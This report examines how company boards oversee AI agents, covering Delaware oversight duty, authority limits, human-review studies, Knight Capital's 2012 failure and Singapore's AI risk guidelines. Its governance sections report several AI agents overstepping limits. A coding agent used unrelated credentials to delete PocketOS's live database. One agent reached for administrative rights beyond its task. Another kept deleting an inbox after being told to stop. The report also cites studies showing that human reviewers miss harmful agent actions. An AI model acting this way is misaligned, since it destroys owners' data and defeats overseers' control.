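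A suit against the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, may lead to a ruling on AI. Eslinger (2026) reported on 12 November that shareholders had filed a derivative suit in a federal court in California. They allege that the directors are ignoring red flags that the company misleads the public and unlawfully trains its AI models on creative works, images and voiceprints. No court has found any of this to be true. Alphabet is a Delaware company, so the California court would probably apply Delaware's law on directors' duties. But the case would be about how people at Alphabet built its models, not about an agent that breaks the law while serving customers.

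### Does AI change the duty?

In *Algorithmic Oversight*, the legal scholar Pierluigi Matera argues that existing law can cope with AI. He says AI changes how directors prove that they acted in good faith but leaves the standard of bad faith as it is. His main concern is AI that companies use for monitoring, such as software that screens payments for fraud or sorts employees' complaints. This software affects which problems reach the board. Directors needn't understand how it works inside, but they should know where the company relies on it, who is responsible for it, and how anyone would find out if it stopped working.

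If the software misses a fraud, the directors have received no warning and can't have consciously ignored one. But Matera says that a sign of failing monitoring can also be a red flag. Suppose a fraud-detection model picks out 300 suspicious refunds a week, and after an update the number falls to 40. If the finance team is writing off more stolen refunds over the same weeks, the model has probably stopped detecting some of the fraud, although a report that showed only the lower number might look like good news. Directors who see both figures and continue to trust the model are in a much weaker position than directors who never saw either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* sets out Matera's further point that AI can itself become a mission-critical risk. A bank that relies on AI to detect money laundering would then need board-level reporting on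 that system, as Blue Bell's board needed reports on food safety.

Matera published this argument before the August 2026 Boeing ruling, which suggests that his red flags will seldom lead to liability. The number of alerts can fall for harmless reasons, and managers can usually show that they are looking into the drop. On Zurn's reasoning, a known fault that managers are working on is a reason for caution, at least until it points clearly to lawbreaking or serious harm. Matera's advice to keep records of reviews and responses fits the ruling well. But such records can also be used against directors, because a company that logs everything its agents do may create evidence that someone knew about a problem.

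Other writers disagree about whether the duty as a whole has grown too large or does too little. *Conceptualizing Caremark* (2025) gives some support to the first view, observing that an oversight suit now follows virtually every corporate fiasco, although courts have said remarkably little about what counts as a breach. Shiman (2025), in *Oversizing Caremark*, studied every Delaware case under the doctrine and concluded that its reputation, rather than the duty itself, has grown too large. Boards have changed their practices for fear of liability that judges rarely impose.

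The suit against Meta's leaders over users' privacy illustrates both views. Shareholders claimed billions of dollars, and in July 2025 the case became the first of its kind to reach trial, according to DLA Piper (2025). It settled after one day. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law* (2025) noted that no shareholder had ever won on a theory of total lack of oversight. Such suits can still be expensive to settle. The settlement of an earlier suit at Boeing provided for a payment of $237.5 million to the company. For the board of a company that uses AI agents, the practical danger is a suit that survives a motion to dismiss, and the kind of records Matera recommends could decide whether one does.

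### Relying on reports that AI helped to write

Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and board committees. It also protects reliance on outside experts, provided the company chose them with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the experts' competence. Michael Peregrine and Aaron Sorensen explain on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that this right to rely on others follows from the board's power to delegate. Without it, directors would have to repeat the work they had delegated.

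The statute assumes that a person is responsible for each report. An AI system isn't a person with professional competence, so lawyers writing on Mondaq argue that directors are protected only if they rely on the people who use and check its output. Suppose the customer-service director has an AI system summarise 3,000 complaints for the board, and the summary leaves out 60 customers whom the refund agent wrongly refused. If she compared the summary with a sample of the complaints and presented it as her own report, the directors can say that they relied on her. If she pasted it in unread, and they knew that nobody was checking such summaries, they would struggle to argue that their reliance was reasonable.

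Section 141(e) also protects reliance on the company's own records, and a director might argue that an agent's automatic log of its refunds is such a record. The argument is stronger for a list of refunds than for the agent's explanation of why it made them, but no court seems to have ruled on it. The Australian law firm Lander & Rogers advises boards to have management disclose when it used AI to prepare board papers and confirm that someone verified the result. The American firm Goodwin (2026) says that any AI tools the directors themselves use to select or summarise information also become part of the board's reporting system and need controls.

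Losing the protection of section 141(e) does not necessarily make a director liable for damages. A director who trusted an unchecked summary has probably been careless, but the company's charter may excuse her from damages for carelessness. To show bad faith, shareholders would need evidence that she knew the reports were unreliable and did nothing about it.

### When a board knows the agent will break the law

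Delaware judges treat business risk and lawbreaking differently. A board may accept losing £10,000 a day to wrongly approved refunds in order to offer a cheap and fast service, and a court will almost never question that choice. But the board may not accept breaking the law for the same benefit. In the *Massey Energy* case of 2011, which followed a mining company's disregard of safety laws, the Court of Chancery held that directors can't be loyal to a company while knowingly making it profit from illegality.

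An AI agent makes this distinction hard to apply. Suppose the refund agent, besides its wrong approvals, refuses 0.1% of all requests when the law entitles the customer to a refund. That is 40 unlawful refusals a day, or 14,600 a year. Nobody knows in advance which customers the agent will wrongly refuse, but the directors have read the test results and can predict the total quite accurately. If they let the agent continue, one could say that they are knowingly causing the company to break the law.

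Yet the same is true of any large employer. A company with 10,000 delivery drivers knows that some will speed tomorrow, and no one thinks its directors are disloyal for sending them out. Allen accepted in *Caremark* that violations would occur under even a well-designed system, and Zurn relied on an earlier judge's distinction between imperfect compliance and purposeful lawbreaking. Her treatment of stamping is the best guide available. Boeing's directors knew that workers were breaking the rules at a steady rate, but they avoided liability because managers were making a serious effort to stop it. On this reasoning, knowing the rate isn't itself bad faith, and the board's response matters much more.

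Directors face a harder decision when a remedy would cost the company more than it saves. Suppose employees could review the agent's most doubtful refusals for £400,000 a year and catch 30 of the 40 unlawful ones each day. The retailer would also have to pay about £550,000 a year in refunds it had been withholding, at £50 each. Directors who applied Jensen and Meckling's reasoning, and counted only the owners' losses, would reject the review unless it saved at least £950,000 a year in fines, lawsuits and lost custom. But if the minutes show that they rejected it because the unlawful refusals were profitable, their decision begins to resemble *Massey*. The drivers' employer would be in similar trouble if it set delivery times that only a speeding driver could meet.

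The answer changes if no better remedy exists. If clerks would wrongly refuse 0.3% of requests, replacing the agent with clerks would triple the number of unlawful refusals, and it would be strange for a court to call the directors disloyal for keeping the agent. The directors would still need to pay the refused customers they can identify and keep looking for improvements. Some laws require only reasonable precautions, so an occasional wrong refusal may not violate them. A compliance review should establish which kind of law applies before the board discusses an acceptable error rate.

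A board overseeing AI agents is in a weaker position than Boeing's. Its company can measure an agent's violations and often reduce them by changing a setting, whereas retraining thousands of factory workers is slow and uncertain. The company can also switch the agent off in minutes. Each month that the violation rate stays the same therefore looks more like a decision to accept it. No court has said how long directors may tolerate an unchanged rate of lawbreaking before they are acting in bad faith. Robert Rhee, in an October 2026 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, classes knowing violation of the law and failure of oversight as separate forms of corporate bad faith. A board that tolerates a measured rate of unlawful decisions could be accused of both.

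### Britain and Australia

British and Australian directors can breach their duties through carelessness alone. Section 174 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 requires reasonable care, skill and diligence, and a director who delegates a task must still supervise it. Lawyers writing on Mondaq conclude that a director who fails to question flawed AI analysis could be liable if the company loses money. Australia's section 180 is similar, and the country's companies regulator, ASIC, enforces it in court. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), the court found directors in breach for approving accounts that misclassified large debts. They had relied on managers and auditors, but they should have read the accounts carefully enough to notice the error. Corrs' *AI in the boardroom* says the more recent *Star* decision depended on whether directors had put themselves in a position to receive the information they needed.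 In the *RI Advice* ruling of 2022, a financial firm had managed a known cyber risk inadequately, but the duty it breached applies to licensed firms, not to their directors. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) applies the general standard to agents that employees use without approval. It argues that directors ought to know about the harm such agents can do, whether or not they know that the agents exist. In Delaware, a director who didn't know would normally have a defence, as long as the board had tried to set up a system for finding out.

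## Giving an agent authority and taking it back

Directors may have to answer for what an agent does, so before anyone switches it on, they need to decide what it is allowed to do. A board can do this by adding agents to the company's delegation of authority. But companies wrote these delegations for people, who make a limited number of decisions a day and usually ask before doing something drastic, so some of the limits need rethinking.

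### Who grants what

The board approves a class of decisions and the limits on it. The retailer's board might resolve that software may decide refund requests of up to £200 each, within a daily total, and may not close customers' accounts. The board doesn't approve the particular agent, whose model and instructions may change every few weeks. Within those limits, management then grants the agent permissions, meaning the logins and access rights that let it read orders and send payments. Evans and colleagues suggest that companies write role descriptions and authority schedules for agents as they do for staff, give each agent its own identity, and put time limits on its permissions. Time limits are useful because a forgotten agent then loses its access automatically.

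An agent can easily have technical permission to do things that nobody authorised it to do. A clerk who may not approve expenses usually has no login for approving them, but an agent that books travel, in an example from Evans and colleagues, may need access that also lets it approve expenses or move budgets. Blycha and colleagues argue that current technical systems can prove that an agent had permission to act, but not under what legal authority it acted or whether anyone validly granted that authority. They also argue that a responsible director could not approve an agent without measures that limit its authority and allow the company to revoke it, because published incidents have made this kind of harm foreseeable.

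Each agent also needs a named person who is accountable for it. Patel (2026), in *What does agentic AI mean for boards?*, says Board Intelligence, which sells software to boards, requires a named human owner for every use of AI. Sharma, in *From systems of record to systems of trust*, wants a named executive to be responsible for the consequences of an agent's actions. Neither offers evidence that naming an owner improves results, but only a person can lose their job over an agent's mistakes. At the retailer, the customer-service director needs the power to lower the agent's limits herself. She also needs a deputy for nights and holidays, when the agent keeps working.

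### Limits on what an agent may do

The most familiar limit is an amount per act, but it does little to restrain a fast agent. The refund agent handles 40,000 requests a day and may pay up to £200 on each, so the limit allows it to pay out £8 million a day, four times the total that customers normally request. A clerk with the same limit decides about a hundred requests a day and so can pay out no more than £20,000. Much of the protection came from the clerk's slower pace, which schedules of authority don't mention.

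The board should therefore cap total daily refunds as well. If refunds normally come to a little under £2 million a day, a cap of £2.5 million leaves room for a busy day and cuts the worst case by more than two-thirds. An agent could still reach the daily cap in minutes, so management might add an hourly one. It might also cap payments per order, since five payments of £180 on one £900 order would each pass the £200 test. But these caps won't reveal a gradual rise in wrong approvals. If the rate rose from 0.5% to 5%, payments would grow by only £90,000 a day and stay well under the daily cap.

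Some decisions should go to a person regardless of the amount involved. Evans and colleagues suggest that boards agree on "bright lines", actions an agent must never take on its own. Their examples are decisions with significant legal consequences, actions that affect vulnerable people, and irreversible or high-value transactions. Irreversible actions deserve the strictest treatment, because seeking approval afterwards is no use if nobody can undo them.

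An incident at PocketOS, a small American company that makes booking software for car-rental firms, shows how such a limit can fail. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* gives the founder's account. An AI coding agent was doing routine work in a test area when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found a means of access to Railway, the company's cloud supplier, that was unrelated to its task. It used this access to delete a storage volume containing the live customer data and the latest backups, which took nine seconds. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026 and adds that some rental firms couldn't find the records of people arriving to collect their cars.

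According to Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, PocketOS had instructed the agent not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. But the agent had enough access to break this rule, and no other control stopped it. Railway gave people who deleted a volume through its control panel 48 hours to undo it, but deletions requested by software took effect immediately. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway recovered the data and extended the delay to deletions requested by software. Most of this account comes from PocketOS's founder, who had reason to blame his suppliers, but Railway confirmed the gap in its safeguard.

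A board that bars an act should therefore ask whether the agent lacks the access to do it or has only been told not to. Where the agent needs the access, a delay can make the act reversible. The retailer could hold refunds above £100 for a day, which would annoy some customers but give staff a chance to cancel a bad batch.

The last limit concerns whether an agent may pass its authority to other agents, since some can create helpers to share the work. If the refund agent started ten helpers and each had its own £2.5 million cap, the retailer would have authorised £25 million a day without anyone deciding to. Helpers' payments should count towards the original cap, and no agent should be able to grant more access than it holds. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent at the company that tried to use more access than its task called for. Someone had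 asked it to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check caught the mismatch.

### What human review costs

Approval by a person is the most expensive limit on an agent, though it looks like the safest. Suppose an employee needs two minutes to check one of the refund agent's decisions. Checking all 40,000 made each day would take about 1,333 hours, or the work of about 167 people on eight-hour days. The agent replaced about 400 clerks, so full review would use about 40% of the labour it saved. At £30,000 a year each, the reviewers would cost £5 million a year, before any cover for weekends. The wrong approvals cost £3.65 million a year, so the retailer would lose money on the review even if it caught every one.

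Reviewing only refusals takes fewer people, about 17 if the agent refuses a tenth of requests. It is also the only review that would help customers who were wrongly refused money they were owed.

Checking a random 2% of all decisions means reviewing 800 a day, which takes about four people. The sample contains only about four of the day's 200 wrong approvals, so it does almost nothing to stop them, but it does show whether the agent is getting worse. If the error rate rose to 5%, the sample would contain about 40 wrong approvals, and reviewers who missed half of them would still find about 20 a day, up from two.

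A company can also send its reviewers the cases most likely to be wrong, and the workload then depends on more than the agent's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At the retailer's volume and two minutes a case, the first would need about 65 reviewers and the second about 49. Directors can't work out how many reviewers a system will need from the supplier's accuracy figure alone.

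### Whether reviewers catch the errors

These calculations don't show how often reviewers notice that a decision they review is wrong. In several experiments from 2026, people often failed to notice wrong decisions.

The largest study comes from Anthropic, which paid 1,053 testers to work with a coding agent that asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, one request was changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published the result to support making that check the default in its product. The testers were also not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, but Anthropic's ordinary users approve 97% of permission requests too. When the agent shows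 those users a whole plan instead, they reject 39%, so people seem to review more carefully when requests are less frequent and more important.

Setting rules in advance doesn't necessarily prevent an agent from overstepping. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on every action approved 40.3% of those seven. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and private information. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant did ask, they approved 67% of the actions that overstepped.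 Yan recruited some extra people for this group alone, which weakens the comparison. Still, most of the group's rules left the decision to a person at the time of the action, much as a board does when it settles every hard question about an agent's authority by requiring a person's approval.

Reviewers are also poor judges of their own work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a fault that the supplied tests didn't reveal. The participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide to whether they had found the fault, averaging 10.8 minutes when they had and 5.8 when they hadn't. People were more careful after a visible failure, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden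 faults that came straight afterwards, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The size of that drop is uncertain because the numbers are small.

If the retailer's 167 reviewers did as well as these participants, they would catch about 79 of the 200 wrong approvals a day and save £1.4 million a year, but their wages would cost £5 million. Refunds are simpler than code, so the reviewers might do better, but the retailer can find out only by testing them with known errors.

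Some harmful acts are hard to recognise because nothing is wrong with the act itself. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of an agent that may send an outside auditor summary totals only. Several steps earlier, the agent has copied raw invoice lines into a file. It now asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a person who sees only the last step has no reason to refuse. Eighty volunteers made 12 decisions each on cases of this kind and on simpler ones, half of them legitimate. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

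| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden acts approved | Legitimate acts approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the act | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Reviewers clearly made better decisions when they had more information. The benefit of organising that information is less certain, because after statistical adjustment the difference between the last two displays could be zero. Reviewers using the best display still approved almost a quarter of the forbidden acts, and they took twice as long as with the short description, so a company would need twice as many reviewers. A clearer display can also mislead people. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant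 Oversight* (2026) reports user studies in which one display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

Outside the laboratory, people tire of being asked for permission. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. Some did so because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session.

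Some of the evidence is more encouraging. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked debt cases in which the defendant had not responded to the court. An AI assistant that cited the relevant documents raised their accuracy by 6% and cut their time by more than 25%. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews studies of judges who see computer-generated risk scores and finds no sign that judges rely on the scores too much, although the scores also have little effect. In both settings people judged cases themselves with the evidence in front of them, whereas the participants who did badly were mostly approving something an agent had already prepared. The retailer could have its reviewers judge cases themselves too, by showing them the order, the photograph and the returns policy and asking for their decision before revealing the agent's.

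*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests combining kinds of oversight according to the stakes. Approving each decision gives the most control, but at high volume reviewers start approving without checking. People who watch for exceptions become less attentive over time, and those who review only totals notice harm to individuals late. A company would therefore keep individual approval for cases above a certain value or involving vulnerable people, and monitor the rest. The retailer's £200 threshold follows this pattern and leaves most refunds without a person's approval, so the limits on them have to work automatically.

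### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software sent the market millions of orders that no customer wanted, and the company lost more than $460 million. The software followed fixed rules and was not an AI agent, but it acted faster than people could review and ran as copies on eight servers. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

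The software split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them out for trading. It still contained code for an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter was supposed to stop Power Peg once it had filled an order, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't check that Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, Knight's engineers prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. They meant to replace the Power Peg code with new code that reused its switch. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

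From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the switch turned on Power Peg, which had lost its counter and kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes the software turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. By then Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

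Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades accumulated, but no automatic control connected that limit to the software sending the orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight knew how to build an automatic control, because one of its trading groups had software that shut down some of its strategies when they exceeded their loss limits.

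Knight also had no procedure for an emergency. Engineers looked for the fault while the software kept trading. While trying to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which turned on Power Peg there too. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Under the SEC's market access rule, a broker's chief executive must certify every year that its risk controls comply. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed a statement that the company had "processes" to comply, which is a weaker claim. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that he believed he was certifying compliance. Eight senior employees had given him certificates with a similar error. In the reviews behind the certificate, nobody had considered whether the order software might malfunction, so better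 wording wouldn't have made Knight safer. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under the rule. A director who receives a similar assurance about an agent should ask what failures the people signing it considered.

### Stopping an agent and working without it

If Knight had connected its $2 million limit to its order software, the software could have stopped automatically, long before anyone understood the fault. The payment system should likewise block further refunds once the refund agent reaches its daily cap.

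People need to be able to stop the agent too. Evans and colleagues say that stopping it should require no specialised technical knowledge, and that companies should test the shutdown procedure as they test other plans for keeping the business running. It makes sense to let many people stop an agent but few restart it. A shift supervisor who wrongly stops the refund agent for an hour delays about 1,700 decisions, while one who waits for the director to return a call may let a serious fault continue. Restarting the agent could require consent from both the director and a risk specialist who doesn't report to her, because she is under pressure to clear the backlog.

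An agent may keep acting after it is told to stop. Yan cites a case in which an agent began deleting messages from a safety researcher's inbox, although she had told it to confirm before acting, and carried on when she told it to stop. A reliable stop cancels the agent's access to the payment system, the access of any helpers it has created, and any payments still waiting to go out. Staff should do this before they look for the cause, the reverse of what happened at Knight.

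The same applies to agents that are still being tested. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) reports that California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over 700 test agents that allegedly attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Blycha and colleagues say the complaint, filed on 16 November 2026, alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. If the allegations are right, a company can harm outsiders with an agent it has not deployed.

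People hesitate to stop a system that the business can't do without. Once the retailer has let its 400 clerks go, its four reviewers could decide fewer than 400 requests a day by hand, at five minutes each, while 40,000 more arrive. The retailer needs a fallback it can start the same day. Simple software could refund cheap items under a fixed rule, staff from other departments could take urgent cases, and everyone else would get a message about a delay. The retailer could also return to an earlier version of the model, if its supplier still offers one. Often it won't have to stop the agent completely. Cutting the agent's refund limit from £200 to £20 would let it continue to issue many small refunds while someone investigates.

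### Putting past decisions right

Stopping the agent doesn't help the people it has already treated wrongly. The company may owe them something even if the agent exceeded its authority. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* explains that a promise made by a chatbot without authority may not change a contract. The customer may still have a claim for relying on it, and the company may have to investigate, look for others who received the same answer, and put the harm right.

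Suppose a faulty update raises the refund agent's unlawful refusals from 40 a day to 400, and the retailer notices after 20 days. It owes about 8,000 people a total of about £400,000, and their cases are among 800,000 decisions. If the agent refused a tenth of requests, staff can check only the 80,000 refusals, which would take 16 people about a month at two minutes each. A corrected version of the agent could first sort the refusals, so that staff start with those it would have approved. They should also check a sample of the other refusals, because both versions may share the same mistake. The retailer would probably write off most of the refunds it paid by mistake, since recovering £50 from a customer can cost more than £50.

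None of this is possible without a record of what the agent saw, what it decided and which version of the model it used. The company has to keep that record after it retires the agent. Patel quotes Eddie Lamb, head of cyber security at the insurer Hiscox, on how hard it is to reconstruct events after a company retires a model that has made tens of thousands of decisions. Before signing a contract to rent a model, a company should settle which of these records it will hold itself.

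Management shouldn't need the board's consent to stop an agent, but the board should decide in advance which stoppages it wants to hear about at once. It would be sensible to include those caused by any act the board had barred, any breach of a total limit, and any fault that leaves the company owing money to many customers. The thresholds should be set with those for the board's other alerts. In the most serious cases, the board might also reserve the decision to restart the agent, or it might withdraw the agent's authority altogether if the owner can't explain what went wrong.

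The directors should then ask where else the same fault could occur. In October 2011, ten months before its collapse in the market, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote live prices. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised Knight for preventing only an exact repetition of the error, without considering whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. If an update makes the refund agent misread the returns policy, the retailer should check every other agent that uses the same model before restarting the refund agent.

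## Finding the agents and entering them in the risk register

The retailer can check every agent that runs on a faulty model only if it has recorded which agents use that model. This record belongs in the AI inventory. The risk register also depends on the inventory, since nobody can rate the risk of an agent they don't know about.

On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines that cover the steps from finding AI systems to rating their risks. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that they apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies. A retailer doesn't have to follow them, but most of the steps would suit any company that uses agents.

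### Agents that nobody approved

Some agents start work in a company without approval from anyone in charge. An accounts clerk might connect an AI assistant to her work email and let it answer suppliers. An engineer might write an agent to tidy up test data and leave it running when he changes teams. Others arrive inside software the company already has. If the supplier of the retailer's staff-rota program adds an agent that reassigns shifts, the retailer may learn about it from an employee whose shift has moved. ASIFMA (2026), an association of banks, asset managers and other firms in Asia's capital markets, told MAS that most outside services are likely to incorporate AI.

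A company can search for agents with software. Airia, which sells such software, lists the places to look: network traffic, browsers and work devices, program code, login records, links between cloud services, and the company's own calls to AI services. Network traffic shows that an employee uses an AI service, but may not show whether the AI answers her questions or acts for her. Login records are more useful for finding agents, because an agent can do little without access. A security team can list every credential that lets software read email or send payments, then ask who uses it and why. This misses an agent that works through an employee's own login, because its activity looks like hers. Airia advertises that its product reveals all of a company's AI within 24 to 48 hours. A buyer can't easily check this claim, because it doesn't know about the agents the product missed.

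The other approach is to ask people. Each quarter, managers can sign a statement listing the agents their teams use. Purchasing staff can question suppliers, and the finance team can look for AI subscriptions in expense claims. ASIFMA asked MAS whether it expected automated discovery, signed statements or a combination. A combination is better, because the two methods miss different agents, and a company can compare their results to estimate how many it hasn't found.

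A company can estimate how many agents it has missed by comparing two lists, much as biologists estimate fish populations. If a technical search finds 60 agents, managers report 40, and 30 appear on both lists, the company knows of 70. The search found 30 of the 40 agents that managers reported, or 75%. If it found the same share of all the company's agents, there are 60 ÷ 0.75 = 80 in total, and about ten are still missing. The real number is probably higher, because an agent run on a personal laptop is likely to be missing from both lists.

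Employees also have reasons not to report the agents they use. In Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive tells a stricter board less. A clerk may likewise withhold information if they expect to lose a useful agent or be disciplined for using it. A company might therefore learn of more agents if it let staff register existing ones without penalty for a month or two.

After that, registration could become a condition of access. The Business Times' *How banks in Singapore put agentic AI to work* describes an industry white paper that MAS unveiled in July 2026, with checkpoints that check and record an agent's proposed action before it happens. One checkpoint verifies that the agent is recognised and registered. At the retailer, the payment system could reject any request from software that isn't in the inventory, so an unregistered agent couldn't pay refunds through it. The check protects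 only systems that have it, so it would not have stopped the accounts clerk's assistant from promising a supplier early payment by email.

Customers' agents don't belong in the company's inventory, so they need a different check. MAS plans a "know your agent" protocol that would show a financial institution whom an agent represents and what authority it has, according to The Straits Times' *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details*.

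### What to record about each agent

MAS published its draft guidelines in November 2025. Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* lists the details proposed for an inventory in the draft, including each system's purpose and scope, model type, data, dependencies, lifecycle stage, risk rating, validation status and the people responsible for it. The final guidelines also call for the inventory to include each system's approved uses.

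These fields would describe a credit-scoring model quite well. An agent's line should also list which systems the agent can read or change, how much it may spend, whether it can create helpers, and how to stop it. The refund agent's line would show that it reads orders and customers' messages, sends payments of up to £200, runs on a rented model that the supplier can update without notice, and belongs to the customer-service director.

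ASIFMA objected that recording every detail of every use would be an immense burden and might discourage companies from adopting AI. It wanted full records only for higher-risk uses and a few details for the rest. That seems reasonable as long as the shorter records still include the agent's permissions and the model it runs on. Even an agent used for routine work can have dangerous access. PocketOS's coding agent, for example, deleted live data during a routine task.

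ASIFMA also found the draft unclear about whether several agents on one system need separate lines. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* explains that the draft distinguished a model, a system that may contain several models, and a use case, which is the real situation where someone applies them. A company could give each model its own line and add a linked line for each agent that uses the model. The copies of the refund agent that together do the work of 400 clerks would need only one line, because they share the same instructions and permissions. If the retailer also used the model to approve suppliers' invoices, that use would need a second line with its own limits and owner.

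A central list of models makes these links easier to maintain. The Business Times' *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions with case studies* reports that the Singaporean bank DBS tracks all its AI models in one repository throughout their life cycles. A consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other companies, led by the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), developed the toolkit.

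### What Singapore's regulator expects

MAS's final guidelines require the board and senior management to set a clear risk appetite for AI, along with frameworks and policies for managing it, The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* reports. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* adds that they must review these regularly and establish how staff report incidents. ASIFMA had found the draft's list of board duties too detailed. It wanted boards to set the strategy and risk appetite and leave the rest to committees and managers.

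MAS gives these duties to the board and senior management together, so each institution has to divide them. The board should at least approve the test for deciding which uses of AI are material, meaning important enough to need close control. Managers will apply that test hundreds of times, and directors may never hear of an agent that managers judge not to be material.

The draft required institutions to rate materiality on at least impact, complexity and reliance, before and after controls. The refund agent would rate high on impact because its refunds, though individually small, total £2 million a day. It would rate high on complexity because nobody can predict its next decision from reading its program, and on reliance because no employee reviews the result for most requests.

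ASIFMA's members mostly opposed using complexity as a main factor. They argued that a simple model can seriously harm clients, while a complicated internal tool may do no harm. They also objected that the draft treated all agents as complex, so the factor wouldn't help a board tell them apart. This is a good argument against giving complexity a large weight, but complexity still matters because people take longer to find and fix faults in a system they don't understand. The final guidelines include the extent of an AI system's autonomy and the consequences of poor performance among the factors to consider. Autonomy is useful to rate because the company chooses how much to allow and can reduce it.

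Less important uses need only basic policies, such as a ban on entering confidential information. The Straits Times lists proofreading emails, summarising internal meetings and designing marketing material as examples. An agent that sends the emails itself could fall outside this group, because its mistakes reach customers before any staff have checked them.

The guidelines take effect in two stages. By 7 October 2027, institutions should have their oversight arrangements, inventory and materiality assessments in place. By 7 October 2028, they should also meet the expectations on controls throughout an AI system's life, including testing, monitoring and human oversight, and have the staff and technology to run them. The draft had proposed 12 months for everything. The staging gives institutions time to do the work in a sensible order, but for a year a bank could have a complete inventory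 and still lack the monitoring needed to detect when an agent's performance declines.

MAS also made other changes in response to industry objections. The draft called for a dedicated cross-functional committee where an institution's AI risk was material. ASIFMA replied that existing committees could do the job, and the final guidelines allow this if they provide adequate oversight and coordination. MAS conceded less on suppliers. ASIFMA wanted the guidelines to cover AI that an institution buys directly, but not AI that a supplier uses in delivering a service. MAS still holds institutions accountable for AI in the services they deliver, even if a third party developed or operates it. An institution that can't bring the risk within its appetite should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service.

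The Investment Company Institute (2026), which represents fund managers, questioned whether MAS needed detailed AI guidelines. It argued that fund managers must already give accurate information and run resilient systems whatever technology they use, and that special rules for AI could deter them from adopting useful tools. The FCA's finding that some British firms deployed AI before deciding who governed it counts against this view, because those firms already had general duties to manage their risks.

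MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance is needed for AI agents. The consultation may cover questions that ASIFMA raised in its letter. ASIFMA asked how to measure risks that grow as one agent passes work to another, and whether a "kill switch" must disable a system immediately or might only need to slow it down or restrict its functions.

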